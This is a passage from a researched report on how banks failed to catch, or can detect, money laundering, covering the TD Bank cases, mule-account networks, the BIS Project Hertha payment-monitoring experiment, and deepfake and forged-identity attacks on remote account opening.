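| Cash withdrawals in Colombia | $39 million, November 2019 to November 2022 | Its analysts had described the method in April 2019 | Unspecified for the network; an arrest in October 2023 exposed the employees who helped |

#### Sze's missing name

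Structuring tests would have been little use against Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, because he made little effort to keep his cash deposits below $10,000. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in a day. He put the cash into accounts belonging to other people or to shell companies, then quickly moved it on by wire transfer or official bank cheque. TD filed CTRs, but 564 of them, covering $413 million, did not name Sze as the person making the deposit, and only 20 contained any sign of him.

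TD's system automatically filled in the account holder's details on the currency transaction report (CTR), and staff often left them unchanged. In July 2020, Sze carried out a $372,000 cash transaction in Manhattan while the account holder sat in the background. The CTR named the account holders and their companies as acting for themselves. Anyone who searched the CTRs for large depositors would have found apparently separate customers. Adding up deposits by person also fails when the forms name the wrong person.

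Sze gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions. One employee, assistant manager Wilfredo Aquino, handled about 1,680 bank cheques worth some $92 million for the network and never named Sze on a currency transaction report (CTR). Aquino pleaded guilty in January 2026, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026).

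Many other employees saw what was happening. When one asked how the purchase of over $1 million in bank cheques with cash was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Some filed internal reports, but the overworked team that received them wanted fewer. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting a known customer unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. The procedure resembles Commonwealth Bank's three-month policy. A compliance agent could easily repeat the mistake if its designers taught it to discard duplicate alerts, which can show that the bank's response to the first alert failed.

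TD's central staff also had the figures. In February 2020 an internal report singled out two of Sze's companies for buying $8.5 million in bank cheques, nearly all with cash. The executive who received it didn't read it carefully and wrongly assumed that colleagues had it too. The bank eventually filed SARs on the network, but they left out Sze and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

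If a compliance agent had reviewed this file, it would have received hundreds of complete forms that named the wrong depositor. A bank can reduce that risk by making staff enter the depositor's identity anew for each deposit and by checking some of the forms against identity documents or camera footage.

#### The jewellery companies and the missing alerts

The second network claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery. At least five shell companies opened accounts, and shared signatories linked them from the beginning. The network deposited over $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automatic alert. TD had switched off its rules for large business cash deposits in about 2011, intending to recalibrate and restore them. One of these rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the account in 13 months, and another 271 on business accounts that Sze controlled.

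TD's rules for flagging money that arrives and quickly leaves ignored transfers between TD accounts, so the network could move the cash from one company to another without an alert. A TD employee had pointed out this gap in 2019. Branch staff filed two internal reports about the companies, but TD didn't file its first SAR on them until April 2022, after the police had contacted it. By then the accounts had moved nearly $120 million.

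Those 432 missing alerts are a hypothetical count, and analysts might have closed many of them. Still, the rules already existed, so TD could have noticed these two networks without a new typology report or better software. A language model placed later in the process would have had no alerts to investigate.

#### Colombian cash machines and the insiders

The third network collected money at various banks, sent it to about 30 TD accounts and withdrew it as cash in Colombia, which required many debit cards. TD limited business accounts to 15 cards each but didn't enforce the limit, and the network obtained as many as 46 for one account. Some branches accepted photocopies of passports from people who never appeared in person.

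Five employees in New Jersey and Florida helped launderers who used this method, and two of them opened accounts for this network. They took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account, opened accounts for people who were not present, and unblocked or replaced cards. One employee opened more than 100 accounts, including one while the branch was closed. The accounts they opened were used for 194,940 withdrawals in Colombia.

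FinCEN had warned banks about the method in 2010. In April 2019, seven months before this network began, TD's analysts identified 74 accounts that fitted the method and recommended investigating whether insiders were helping. Over the next 18 months the bank adopted none of their recommendations, partly out of concern for the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. TD did report some of the customers, but it did not identify the insiders until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

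Between 2018 and 2021, TD took almost four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Accounts linked to Sze and to the Colombian network handled another $168 million after the bank had decided to close them. At Commonwealth Bank, customers kept laundering during the 30 days' notice in 20 cases. During such a delay, a bank should at least restrict the account or watch it closely, since the customer may now know that the bank is suspicious.

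### Whether the launderers compared banks

Sze tried to launder money through numerous financial institutions. He told investigators that TD had "by far the most permissive policies and procedures". That wording is the statement's paraphrase, though Courthouse News printed it as a direct quote from Sze. He put almost three quarters of his $653 million through TD. This is good evidence that he compared banks and chose TD as a result, though the evidence for the comparison is his own account, given after he was caught.

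The evidence about the Colombian network comes mainly from what it did. It withdrew about 70% of its Colombian money through TD, which had lax identity checks, plentiful cards and lower fees for foreign withdrawals than similar banks. Any of these could have drawn the network there, and the low fees would have appealed to honest customers too. The statement does not describe the jewellery companies comparing banks.

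At a meeting in September 2019, several mid-level AML managers at TD acknowledged that other banks had tightened their rules and that launderers those banks had shut out were now turning to TD. The other banks' figures would have shown their success in shutting launderers out, but not that the launderers had moved to TD.

None of this establishes that anyone probed the banks systematically. The statement doesn't record which banks Sze tried first, what each refused, or whether he tested them with small sums. He could have learned enough by using several banks and staying with the one that gave him the least trouble. He wouldn't have needed to know a bank's rules to do this, so keeping the rules secret does little to prevent it.

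A bank may still notice that it has become the easy choice for launderers. TD could see its withdrawals growing more than fivefold in Colombia, where its group had no presence, and it knew that competitors were closing the same route. Either fact alone might have had an innocent explanation, but together they gave TD good reason to tighten its card and identity checks in 2019, before most of the money had moved.

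## Mule account networks and the Project Hertha experiment

Da Ying Sze put most of his cash through one bank because it gave him so little trouble. Groups that launder the proceeds of online fraud often spread the money over dozens or hundreds of mule accounts at several banks instead. Each bank then has only part of the evidence, and a compliance agent that works from one bank's records has only that part too.

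According to FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), 156 jurisdictions, about 90% of those assessed, name fraud as a major laundering risk. Countries also observe that fraud schemes increasingly include laundering from the start, using mule networks, a trade in bank accounts and rapid transfers through fintech firms. If so, the accounts are ready before the first victim pays, and a bank that waits for a complaint starts late. FATF's paper is short and has no figures on mule accounts, so the detail has to come from police and court cases.

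### Recruiters, account holders and controllers

A mule network needs people to hold the accounts, someone to recruit them and someone to control the money. A US court sentenced four members of one such ring, according to the IRS's *Nigerian citizen and three other individuals sentenced*. Lisa Farrow recruited two account holders, Victoria Stone and William Atwater. Farrow and another member, Fateru, told them how to open accounts and move the money, and took a share of what they withdrew. Stone opened ten accounts, which received about $1.04 million from various frauds.

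Some account holders do much less. Hong Kong Free Press' *Indonesian domestic workers among 20 arrested in Hong Kong* (2024) reported that a syndicate offered foreign domestic workers HK$1,000 to HK$2,500 (about US$130 to US$320) to open accounts. Syndicate members met them in parks, fast food shops and hotel rooms, opened the accounts with them on a phone, and then took full control of the accounts. Unlike criminals who open accounts with deepfakes, the syndicate used real, cooperating people with their own documents, so an identity check is unlikely to catch this. A bank has a better chance of noticing the change of control afterwards, for example when someone starts using the account from a different device.

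The recruiter and the controller may be far apart. In November 2026, Mumbai police arrested a man who allegedly collected account holders' cards and documents and forwarded them to an accomplice in Goa. Police seized papers for 48 accounts, according to Rediff's *How Mumbai Police Uncovered A Cyber Fraud Network* (2026). Delhi police say a network there had help inside the banks, as the Colombian network had at TD. They arrested a branch manager and accused other bank staff of helping to bypass KYC checks, according to IANS's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026).

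The Delhi police also recovered 248 complete account kits. A network with that many accounts can keep operating when some are frozen, though it is unclear how many of these were already in use. The Commonwealth Bank syndicate similarly moved to 11 other accounts. A network can also survive arrests if they mostly remove account holders, because a controller can replace each one for a few hundred dollars. Hong Kong police arrested more than 10,000 people over fraud in 2024, and 73% of them had mule or shell accounts, according to The Paypers' *Hong Kong authorities uncover a USD 15 mln crypto laundering operation*.

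Mule networks may also switch to a different kind of account. In late 2025, Hong Kong police noticed more scams that used stored-value accounts, a kind of electronic wallet, as mule accounts (The Standard's *13 individuals arrested for money laundering*). Criminals may have been responding to tighter checks at banks, or they may have followed honest customers to a convenient product. A bank whose mule cases fall should check whether cases have risen at wallet providers.

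### How long networks ran before discovery

Hong Kong Customs broke up one large network between 26 August and 15 September 2025 and arrested four people. The group had received HK$2.6 billion (about US$330 million) in suspicious money through three local companies between August 2023 and January 2025. It recruited employees of money changers to open more than 50 accounts at four banks and made over 6,000 transactions, The Standard reported. Customs began its financial investigation in early 2025, about a year and a half after the money began arriving.

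In May 2025, Hong Kong police found a network with many more accounts and much less money. They arrested 12 people. Two were organisers and ten were account holders from mainland China, according to Digital Watch's *Hong Kong breaks up cross-border crypto laundering ring*. Officials wanted tougher sentences for those who rent or sell their accounts, Yau reported in *Hong Kong police smash cross-border syndicate that laundered HK$118 million*.

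The largest number of accounts comes from Spain, where SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reported 800 or more accounts and 67 mules. Euronews' *Desarticulada en España una red que estafó 140 millones online* (2026) described the mules as foreign front men. FATF's scenario of AI agents running hundreds of mule accounts is still a forecast, but human organisers evidently already manage that many.

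| Network | Accounts | Money | Time before discovery | What started the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Customs case, 2025 | More than 50, at four banks | HK$2.6 billion | About 17 months | Unspecified |
| Hong Kong police case, May 2025 | More than 550 | HK$118 million | About 10 months, or nearly two years if recruiting began in mid-2023 | Unspecified |
| Spanish case, July 2026 | At least 800 | €94 million traced | Unspecified | Signs of laundering in 19 linked companies |
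| Delhi case, July 2026 | Hundreds | More than Rs 700 million | Three to four years, police believe | One victim's complaint about Rs 10,000 |

These are mostly police figures from the time of the arrests, and courts may find otherwise. The sums may also count the same money more than once as it passes between accounts.

The two Hong Kong networks would have looked very different to a bank. The accounts in the Customs case handled an average of about HK$52 million each. If the group spread them evenly, each of the four banks held about a dozen and could probably have connected them from its own records, much as TD could have connected the jewellery companies through their shared signatories. The 550 accounts in the police case handled about HK$215,000 (US$27,000) each, an amount that many honest customers receive in a year.

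### What each bank can see

Suppose the import company's owner now works for a network like the one with 550 accounts. A scam victim pays the company for what looks like an order, and the company pays a supplier. The victim's bank learns of the fraud when the victim complains. The supplier's bank can see that several newly formed companies pay the same supplier. The import company's bank sees a customer that was paid and then paid a bill. If its compliance agent reviews the account, it will probably find an invoice for each payment, and every sentence of its report may be accurate.

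A mule network can hide evidence by spreading its accounts across banks. For example, 40 mule accounts form 780 pairs, any of which might share a device, an address or a recipient. If eight banks hold five accounts each, each bank can compare only the ten pairs among its own accounts. Working separately, the eight banks can compare 80 pairs in total, about a tenth of the 780.

*Following the Fraud*, a study by the British research institute RUSI, used Lloyds Bank data on known mules to examine where they sent their money. Digital banks, payment firms and other newer companies received a disproportionate share. A fifth of the tracked money went through a single unnamed firm, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. Lloyds could find this concentration in its outgoing payments, but the receiving firm could not tell from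 its own records that the senders were known mules or that other firms received far less from them.

### How links reveal a group

RUSI also found that over half the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour. If a compliance agent takes up an alert the next morning, most of the money will already be gone. Mumbai police accuse one gang of withdrawing stolen money before banks could freeze it (Dodmani, 2026, *Mumbai Police Bust Mule Account Racket; 7 Arrested, ₹10 Lakh Cash Seized*). According to the US Department of Justice, the conspirators in a Maryland case with 13 guilty pleas often moved the proceeds several times in quick succession, which made the money harder to recover.

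FATF's revised standards require countries to set up ways to suspend payments and freeze money quickly. These measures can work across borders. An operation in 97 countries intercepted $293 million, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026).

Rapid onward payment is by itself a weak sign of a mule account, because honest customers also move money quickly. A hypothetical bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are mules. If 60 of the mules and 5% of the 9,900 honest customers quickly pass on most of a large deposit, a rule for this behaviour flags 60 mules and 495 honest customers, so only about one in nine flagged customers is a mule.

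The bank could then keep only the flagged customers who send the money to a recipient that other flagged customers also pay. If half the flagged mules do so but only 1% of the flagged honest customers, 30 mules and about five honest customers remain, so about six in seven of the remaining flags are correct. These numbers are invented, but the stricter rule should generally improve accuracy because honest people who move money quickly seldom all send it to the same place. Payments to a law firm that handles house purchases are an exception. The stricter rule also misses 70 of the 100 mules, so a bank would use it to decide which cases to examine first and keep its other checks.

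Shared devices can also link accounts. Spanish police seized more than 170 smartphones, which they believe the group used for fraudulent transfers. If the group ran its 800 accounts from those phones, there were almost five accounts per phone. A bank can recognise a phone that has used its app before, but when two accounts on that phone are at different banks, neither bank can see the overlap unless they share the phone's identifier. Honest customers share phones too, for example within a family, and a domestic worker may borrow a friend's phone to open an account.

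Victims' complaints can connect accounts that share neither a device nor a recipient. In August 2026, police in Khar, a part of Mumbai, traced 22 bank accounts linked to 42 complaints involving Rs 74.2 million (Mid-Day, *Mule account racket used in cyber fraud busted*, 2026). Each victim, and at first the victim's bank, knows about only one fraud, so the repeated account numbers stand out only after somebody collects the complaints.

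### The Project Hertha experiment

A payment system's operator can see transfers between all the banks that use it, but knows little about the people behind them. Project Hertha tested how much that view adds to the banks' own monitoring. The Bank of England ran it with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. They published the results in June 2025 in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

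The team needed data from many banks with every illicit account marked. No such real data existed, so it built a simulation. It trained an AI model on anonymised bank data to generate realistic transaction histories, created artificial customers to match British statistics on income and spending, and assigned them to eight artificial banks. It then adjusted the simulation until the results were close to real payment statistics. Finally, it added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds, designed from published reports, academic work and expert advice.

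The finished data covered 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over one year. In the training data, 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were criminal.

The headline comparison used the same type of model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, with three sets of information:

- The banks had everything about their own customers, across all payment methods, but nothing about customers elsewhere.
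- The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver.
- In the combined version, the banks' model also received the payment system's risk score for each account, and learned from past cases when to rely on it.

The team trained the models on data from the first nine months of the year, with seven of the ten kinds of scheme labelled. It then tested them on those seven kinds in the last three months, and separately on the three kinds left unlabelled in training.

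Each model ranked the accounts by risk and flagged the top 1%. The percentages below are the share of all illicit accounts that it flagged. The last column gives the relative gain of the combined version over the banks alone.

| Laundering patterns | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Combined | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Seven in the training labels | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
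| Three left out | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |

The 12% gain is a rise of five percentage points, and the 26% gain on unseen patterns is a rise of eight. (Calculating the relative gains from the rounded percentages gives slightly different results.) The combined version still missed about half of all illicit accounts, and 59% of those in unseen patterns.

In a population of 100,000 accounts, 1,000 would be illicit, as in the training data, and each model would flag 1,000 accounts. The banks alone would flag 440 illicit accounts and 560 innocent ones. With the payment system's score, they would flag 490 illicit accounts and 510 innocent ones. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this gain "material, but small".

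Hertha used a more demanding baseline than Project Aurora, an earlier BIS experiment. Aurora reported a threefold improvement in detection, but its comparison was with banks that worked separately and used fixed rules, so some of the gain could have come from better models. Hertha gave the banks a good model from the start, so its 12% improvement is closer to what the wider view adds by itself.

#### Where the wider view helped

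The payment system's score helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, such as those where many accounts pay into one or one account pays out to many. For some schemes it doubled the accuracy of detection. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with other payment methods. For example, a retail payment system would have recorded little of Sze's cash deposits and bank cheques, however good its software.

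Detection got worse when the banks relied on the score instead of their own monitoring. Taking the higher of the banks' own risk score and the outside one worked less well than letting the banks' model learn where the outside score was reliable. A bank that passes such a score to a compliance agent should likewise expect worse results if the agent treats a high score as conclusive instead of weighing it against what the bank knows about the customer.

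#### How new the unseen patterns were

The 26% gain is the result most relevant to criminals who adapt, but the three unseen patterns were not entirely new. One of them moves money through layers of accounts, as does one of the seven patterns in the training labels. This unseen pattern's warning signs, which include new accounts, risky countries and rapid movement of funds, all appear among those of the labelled patterns. The other two unseen patterns also share several signs with the labelled ones. The test therefore measured how well the models recognise familiar behaviour in a new arrangement. A launderer who avoids the familiar signs would be harder to find.

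Hertha's simulated launderers also never reacted to detection. The models flagged accounts, but no launderer lost one and then tried something else, so the experiment can't show how long the gain would last once criminals knew that the payment system was monitoring them.

The choice of model made a larger difference on the unseen patterns than adding the payment system's score. The team measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model ranks illicit accounts above innocent ones, regardless of how many it flags. Adding the payment system's score to the banks' XGBoost model raised average precision from 0.12 to 0.15, and replacing XGBoost with a deep learning model in this combined version raised it further to 0.24. The team considers anything above 0.30 high for this kind of task, so even the better model fell short of that level on new patterns.

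#### Results without labelled cases

All the figures so far come from models that learned from labelled examples. The team also tried a method that looks for unusual accounts without using labelled examples. Using the payment system's data, it found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the model trained on labels. Picking 1% of the accounts at random would find about 1% of the illicit ones, so the method did better than chance, but 92 to 95% of the accounts it flagged were legitimate.

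This is a serious limit because real labels are scarce. The team knew every illicit account in the simulation, but in the Hong Kong police case the authorities had linked only HK$10 million of the HK$118 million to reported frauds. The group that used stored-value accounts allegedly laundered HK$113 million, while the fraud cases linked to it involved losses of about HK$8 million. Some of the rest may be the same money counted repeatedly, or the proceeds of other crimes. Even so, a model trained only on victims' complaints would classify many accounts in these networks as innocent.

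The BIS Innovation Hub suggests several sources of labels, including banks' past SARs, information from the police, and synthetic examples like its own. SARs are the easiest to obtain, but a payment system trained on TD Bank's SARs would have had very little information about Sze.

Project Hertha's simulation had no business accounts. The Hong Kong Customs network and the Delhi network relied on company accounts, and the Spanish group had 120 business accounts. Companies routinely receive large sums from strangers and pay the money out again, so Hertha's percentages may not hold for business accounts.

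### Shared monitoring in practice

The BIS Innovation Hub's page *Project Hertha* lists the project as ongoing, with the Central Bank of Chile as a further partner, but gives no results beyond those of June 2025.

A related tool, already live in the United Kingdom, traces the proceeds of fraud across Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. It alerts firms to suspected mules and shows them where the money went. The tool starts from a known fraud, whereas Hertha tried to predict which accounts were illicit without one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, examined how 13 of them dealt with suspected mules (FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)*).

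According to a summary by the consultancy Neopay, some firms used the tool well, but others set their own alert thresholds badly and missed alerts. Firms were generally good at investigating the first mule account to receive stolen money, but did less to investigate the accounts it moved to next, where the rest of a network would be. Many also had to wait for other firms to answer when they tried to confirm a suspicion, and with half the money gone in an hour, a slow answer is of little use. These findings show that a firm can receive evidence from across the payment system and still not use it, but they can't confirm or refute Hertha's percentages.

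The National Fraud Database, which firms use to warn one another about fraudsters, has a similar gap. According to i-law, 25 firms closed nearly 200,000 mule accounts between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. The holders of the remaining accounts, roughly 126,000, could apply to another firm without a warning on the database. Some firms had policies against reporting attempted fraud, small losses or customers of certain ages (Professional Security's *FCA on money mules*).

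Underreporting also makes the database a poor measure of whether mule activity is rising. Reports fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, mostly because of fewer cases among people under 30. Yet firms closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to an FCA review cited by AMLP Forum. A bank that watched only the shared reports might conclude that recruiters were giving up. Counting closures as well would guard against that mistake, although closures also rise when banks become stricter.

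### Privacy and people wrongly flagged

Hertha's payment system worked without names or addresses, which shows that useful monitoring doesn't require a central file on everyone, although many real payment systems do store those details. But before a bank can act, someone has to match the coded identifier to a customer, and the bank then has a suspicion that began with payments it couldn't see. The BIS Innovation Hub left legal questions out of the project, but noted that any real system would need a lawful basis for using the data and would have to avoid tipping off suspects.

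Payment system operators can reduce the number of innocent people they flag by flagging fewer accounts, but an operator that flags very few will miss most of a mule network. When Hertha's payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. When it flagged many more, it found up to 51% of illicit accounts, but 73% of its flags were wrong, which would leave banks investigating many innocent customers.

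The harm depends on what the bank does next. A request for an invoice is a nuisance, but a frozen account can prevent someone from receiving wages or paying rent. A mistaken entry in the fraud database would be visible to more than 750 member organisations, including phone companies. The database therefore requires proof that the mule knew what they were doing. This protects people deceived by recruiters, but keeps some real mule accounts out of the database. The FCA has invited the industry to find a better way to handle such cases. One way might be to add a separate category for accounts that criminals have used, without accusing the holders.

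British firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime concerns in 2024/25, ten times as many as in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those customers were innocent, but even a small error rate would affect thousands of people.

A bank should therefore treat a flag from shared monitoring as a reason to investigate, not a finding. The BIS Innovation Hub recommends sending reasons with the score, such as the likely type of scheme and the payments that raised the risk. A compliance agent could then check those reasons against the customer's records, and a person could see whether it had done so. In Hertha's design, the bank also reports the outcome of its investigation to the payment system. If it reports only confirmed criminals, a customer it has cleared may keep a high score, and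 the next bank will start with the same suspicion.

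## Fake identities at remote account opening

The syndicate that recruited domestic workers in Hong Kong needed a cooperating person for every account, but a criminal with a convincing fake identity does not, and can apply again under another name after a refusal. Remote account opening makes this practical because the bank sees only the images and data that the applicant sends.

### The checks and where a fake enters

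Remote account opening usually involves four checks. Software reads the applicant's photograph of an identity document and looks for signs of forgery. It then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie. A liveness check, often a short video in which the applicant responds to prompts, tests whether a real person is at the camera. Finally, the bank compares the applicant's name, date of birth and address with outside records.

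An applicant can pass all four checks without being the person named on the card. The selfie comparison shows only that two pictures have the same face, and the data match shows only that somebody with those details exists. An impostor who puts their own portrait on another person's card passes both. They may also pass the liveness check, because the face at the camera is real.

A fake can reach the bank in two ways. In a presentation attack, the applicant holds something false up to the camera, such as a printed card or a picture on a screen. In an injection attack, the applicant feeds a prepared image or video directly into the data stream, bypassing the camera. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) survey research on forged identity documents in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*. They explain that detectors struggle more with injection because many rely on the physical traces left by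 printing a card or photographing a screen, and an injected file has none.

A bank therefore also needs to check that its pictures came from a live camera. FinCEN's (2024) alert on deepfakes lists third-party webcam plugins as a warning sign because they can let a customer play an old video in place of a live one. Criminals now make such videos in bulk. Police in Qingdao, China, broke up a network that had produced more than 50,000 deepfake face videos to get fake account registrations past facial recognition, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026).

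A stolen identity belongs to a real person, who may eventually notice a strange debt. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into someone who doesn't exist, so there may be nobody to complain. That may help explain how one group in Canada kept a synthetic identity scheme going for seven years. According to Blake's *Uncovering Synthetic Identity Fraud*, the group targeted the entire banking industry, but Toronto police began to unravel the scheme in late 2022 from a single institution's report.

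### Forty-four applications in Hong Kong

In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to make 44 online applications for bank accounts. Thirty succeeded, according to AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025). In half of those, the group had used AI to merge a scammer's face with the cardholder's portrait, and in the other half it had replaced the portrait with a photograph of the scammer.

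The cruder method therefore produced 15 accounts, as many as the deepfakes. Police didn't divide the 14 failures by method, so it's unclear which worked more often. Still, the plain swaps show that the weakness didn't depend on AI. Both the portrait and the selfie came from the applicant, and the banks had no picture of their own to compare them with. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that experts urged the banks to verify new customers through a government platform instead.

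An independent record of the cardholder's face would help against either method. Some documents store one in a chip that a forger can't easily alter, but Das and colleagues note that many remote systems can't read the chips. The cardholders had reported these cards lost in 2023 and 2024, so the banks could have stopped the applications without analyzing the images if they had been able to check a current list of lost cards.

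The group averaged about two applications per card, which looks like probing, and it could have learned from its 14 refusals. Police haven't said in what order the applications came or whether the group changed its forgeries after a refusal. It is also unclear how police found the group. The group had used the accounts to run up HK$860,000 in loans and card purchases and to launder more than HK$1.2 million (about US$150,000), so the first complaint may have come from a lender, a scam victim or one of the cardholders.

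In October 2025 police arrested 22 people over a similar scheme. The group had sent 23 applications to seven banks and stored-value payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*. Its success rate was 83%, against 68% in the April case. The second group was active from September 2024 to April 2025, so it did most or all of its work before the first arrests, and its higher success rate is not evidence that forgers improved after them.

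The second group used stooges as well as fake identities. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reported that the group moved more than HK$190 million through 18 accounts held by stooges, and that 15 of the people arrested held such accounts. A bank that tightened its document checks would still have had to find these stooges.

An earlier Hong Kong group had much less success, obtaining four loans from up to 90 applications made with at least eight stolen cards between September 2022 and July 2023. Its face-swapping program passed facial recognition once, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. The journalist Lo reported that police said they had never before found deepfakes used against financial institutions. Lenders also ask about income, so the low success rate doesn't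 show that banks checked faces better in 2023.

Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, was already working to strengthen banks against deepfakes, especially in identity checks, before the later groups were arrested. It launched a test environment for generative AI in August 2024 and held an anti-fraud workshop with police that November (HKMA, 2025).

### What banks find when they look again

FinCEN based its 2024 alert partly on suspicious activity reports, in which suspected deepfakes had become more common since 2023. Criminals had used AI to alter or generate driving licences and passports, then opened accounts with them. They used some of those accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of scams, cheque fraud and loan fraud.

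FinCEN found that banks "often" detected the fake documents when they re-reviewed a customer's account opening file. They caught others through enhanced due diligence on accounts that already looked suspicious for other reasons, such as a login from an unexpected place or money moved out as soon as it arrived.

A fake found in the file of an open account has already passed the bank's first check. FinCEN's alert doesn't establish how often first checks fail, because it gives no counts and FinCEN's reports can't include undetected fakes. The alert does give banks a good reason to keep the original images and review them later, when the bank has seen how the customer uses the account and may have learned about a kind of forgery that was new when the customer applied.

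FinCEN suggests searching the web for the portrait, which may turn up in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. This works only while forgers take faces from public galleries. The search would find no match for a newly generated face or for one of the merged portraits from Hong Kong. This check has probably become much less useful since FinCEN published it.

FinCEN also recommends live audio or video checks, and warns that an applicant with a fake document may try to avoid them by reporting repeated technical faults or asking to use another channel. Honest customers can have technical problems too, so if a compliance agent handles these requests, the bank should make sure that any alternative is as strict as the live check.

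### One account for each student aid refund

In July 2026 FinCEN (2026) described a change in how criminals collect stolen student aid. The US government pays aid to a student's college, which takes its fees and refunds the rest to the student. Fraud rings enrol "ghost students" under stolen identities, sometimes with AI-made documents that mix stolen and invented details. A student must stay enrolled for 60% of the period to keep the full refund, so some rings use chatbots to do the coursework. The Department of Education says it prevented $1 billion of student aid fraud in 2025.

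Some rings sent several refunds to one account. A bank can notice this fairly easily, because the payment reference may name students who have no connection with the account holder. According to law enforcement, as the rings became more sophisticated, they began paying criminal brokers to open many accounts online, each for a single refund. Such an account looks like that of a new student who has just received aid, and a rule that counts refunds per account won't flag it.

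FinCEN's newer warning signs therefore concern groups of accounts. They include several accounts operated from one device, and a burst of new online accounts that each receive one refund. FinCEN specifies out-of-state or foreign internet addresses, presumably because honest students also open accounts at the start of term, and hundreds may log in from one campus network.

This is good evidence that rings changed their methods, but weaker evidence of why. FinCEN gives no dates or numbers for the change, and rings may have started using brokers because they were cheap or convenient, not because banks had caught the older accounts.

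Other rings pay willing participants, as mule recruiters do. Between 2016 and 2023, one organiser in North Carolina applied for student aid in the names of about 80 "straw students", real people who had supplied their own details. Colleges paid out more than $3.5 million.

### How well software detects forged documents

*DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 contest that tested how well detectors handle documents unlike those they learned from. The contest covered only injection attacks. The organisers designed identity cards for imaginary people, printed and scanned them, and used AI to swap faces or rewrite text. Teams trained their detectors on 786 genuine and 1,572 forged images of these cards. The organisers then tested the detectors on more of the invented cards and on 20,000 images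 of real identity documents, some of them manipulated. The teams never saw these 20,000 images.

Only six of the 26 teams beat TruFor, an existing detector used as the baseline. The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses forgeries or flags genuine documents. The winning team, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, scored 0.991 on the invented cards but 0.719 on the real documents. A program that gave every document the same label could score 0.67 on a set that was half forged. The best score on real documents was 0.788, by a team that scored 0.712 on the invented cards. A bank that chose a detector by its score on the invented cards would therefore have passed over the one that did best on real documents.

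The genuine training images happened to have a different level of compression from the forged ones, so a detector could learn to recognise the compression instead of the forgery. The winning team noticed this and varied the compression during training, but its score on real documents still fell by more than a quarter.

No team's detector did better than chance on one kind of forgery. The organisers made these forgeries by altering a single name or date on real documents, using software they had first trained on similar documents, and blending the edges. To catch changes this small, a bank is better off comparing the text with an outside record than searching the image for signs of editing.

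Presentation attacks leave more traces for detectors to find. Biometric Update reported that in a separate 2025 contest, the best team on one track reached an equal error rate of 6.36%, meaning its detector could be set to miss 6.36% of fakes while rejecting 6.36% of genuine documents. No other team on that track beat the baseline.

#### What general models add

Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models in June 2026. They made 140 fake cards with AI, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, then added 136 images of genuine documents. None of the models had seen these card designs in training. The table shows results for three general vision-language models, which interpret images and text, and two specialised detectors. The first two columns of figures use each model's normal setting.

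| Model | Fakes missed | Genuine documents rejected | Genuine documents rejected when only 1% of fakes pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| DINOv2, trained on other cards | 27% | 38% | 97% |
| Winning DeepID detector | 25% | 62% | 94% |

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them use forged cards. With GPT-5's error rates at its normal setting, the bank would catch 63 forgers and wrongly reject about 580 honest applicants. At the strict setting, it would catch 99 forgers but wrongly reject about 7,700 honest applicants. No bank could rely on either setting without other checks.

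The general models still did better than the specialised ones, with an equal error rate of about 14% for GPT-5 and 29% for the best specialised detector. Earlier work in the survey suggests why. GPT-4o was good at spotting altered text because it could notice mismatched fonts and contradictory details, whereas specialised detectors look mostly for traces in the pixels. But in another study, general models without special training failed almost completely, with equal error rates above 45%, while a small model trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards reached 0.9% and 6%.

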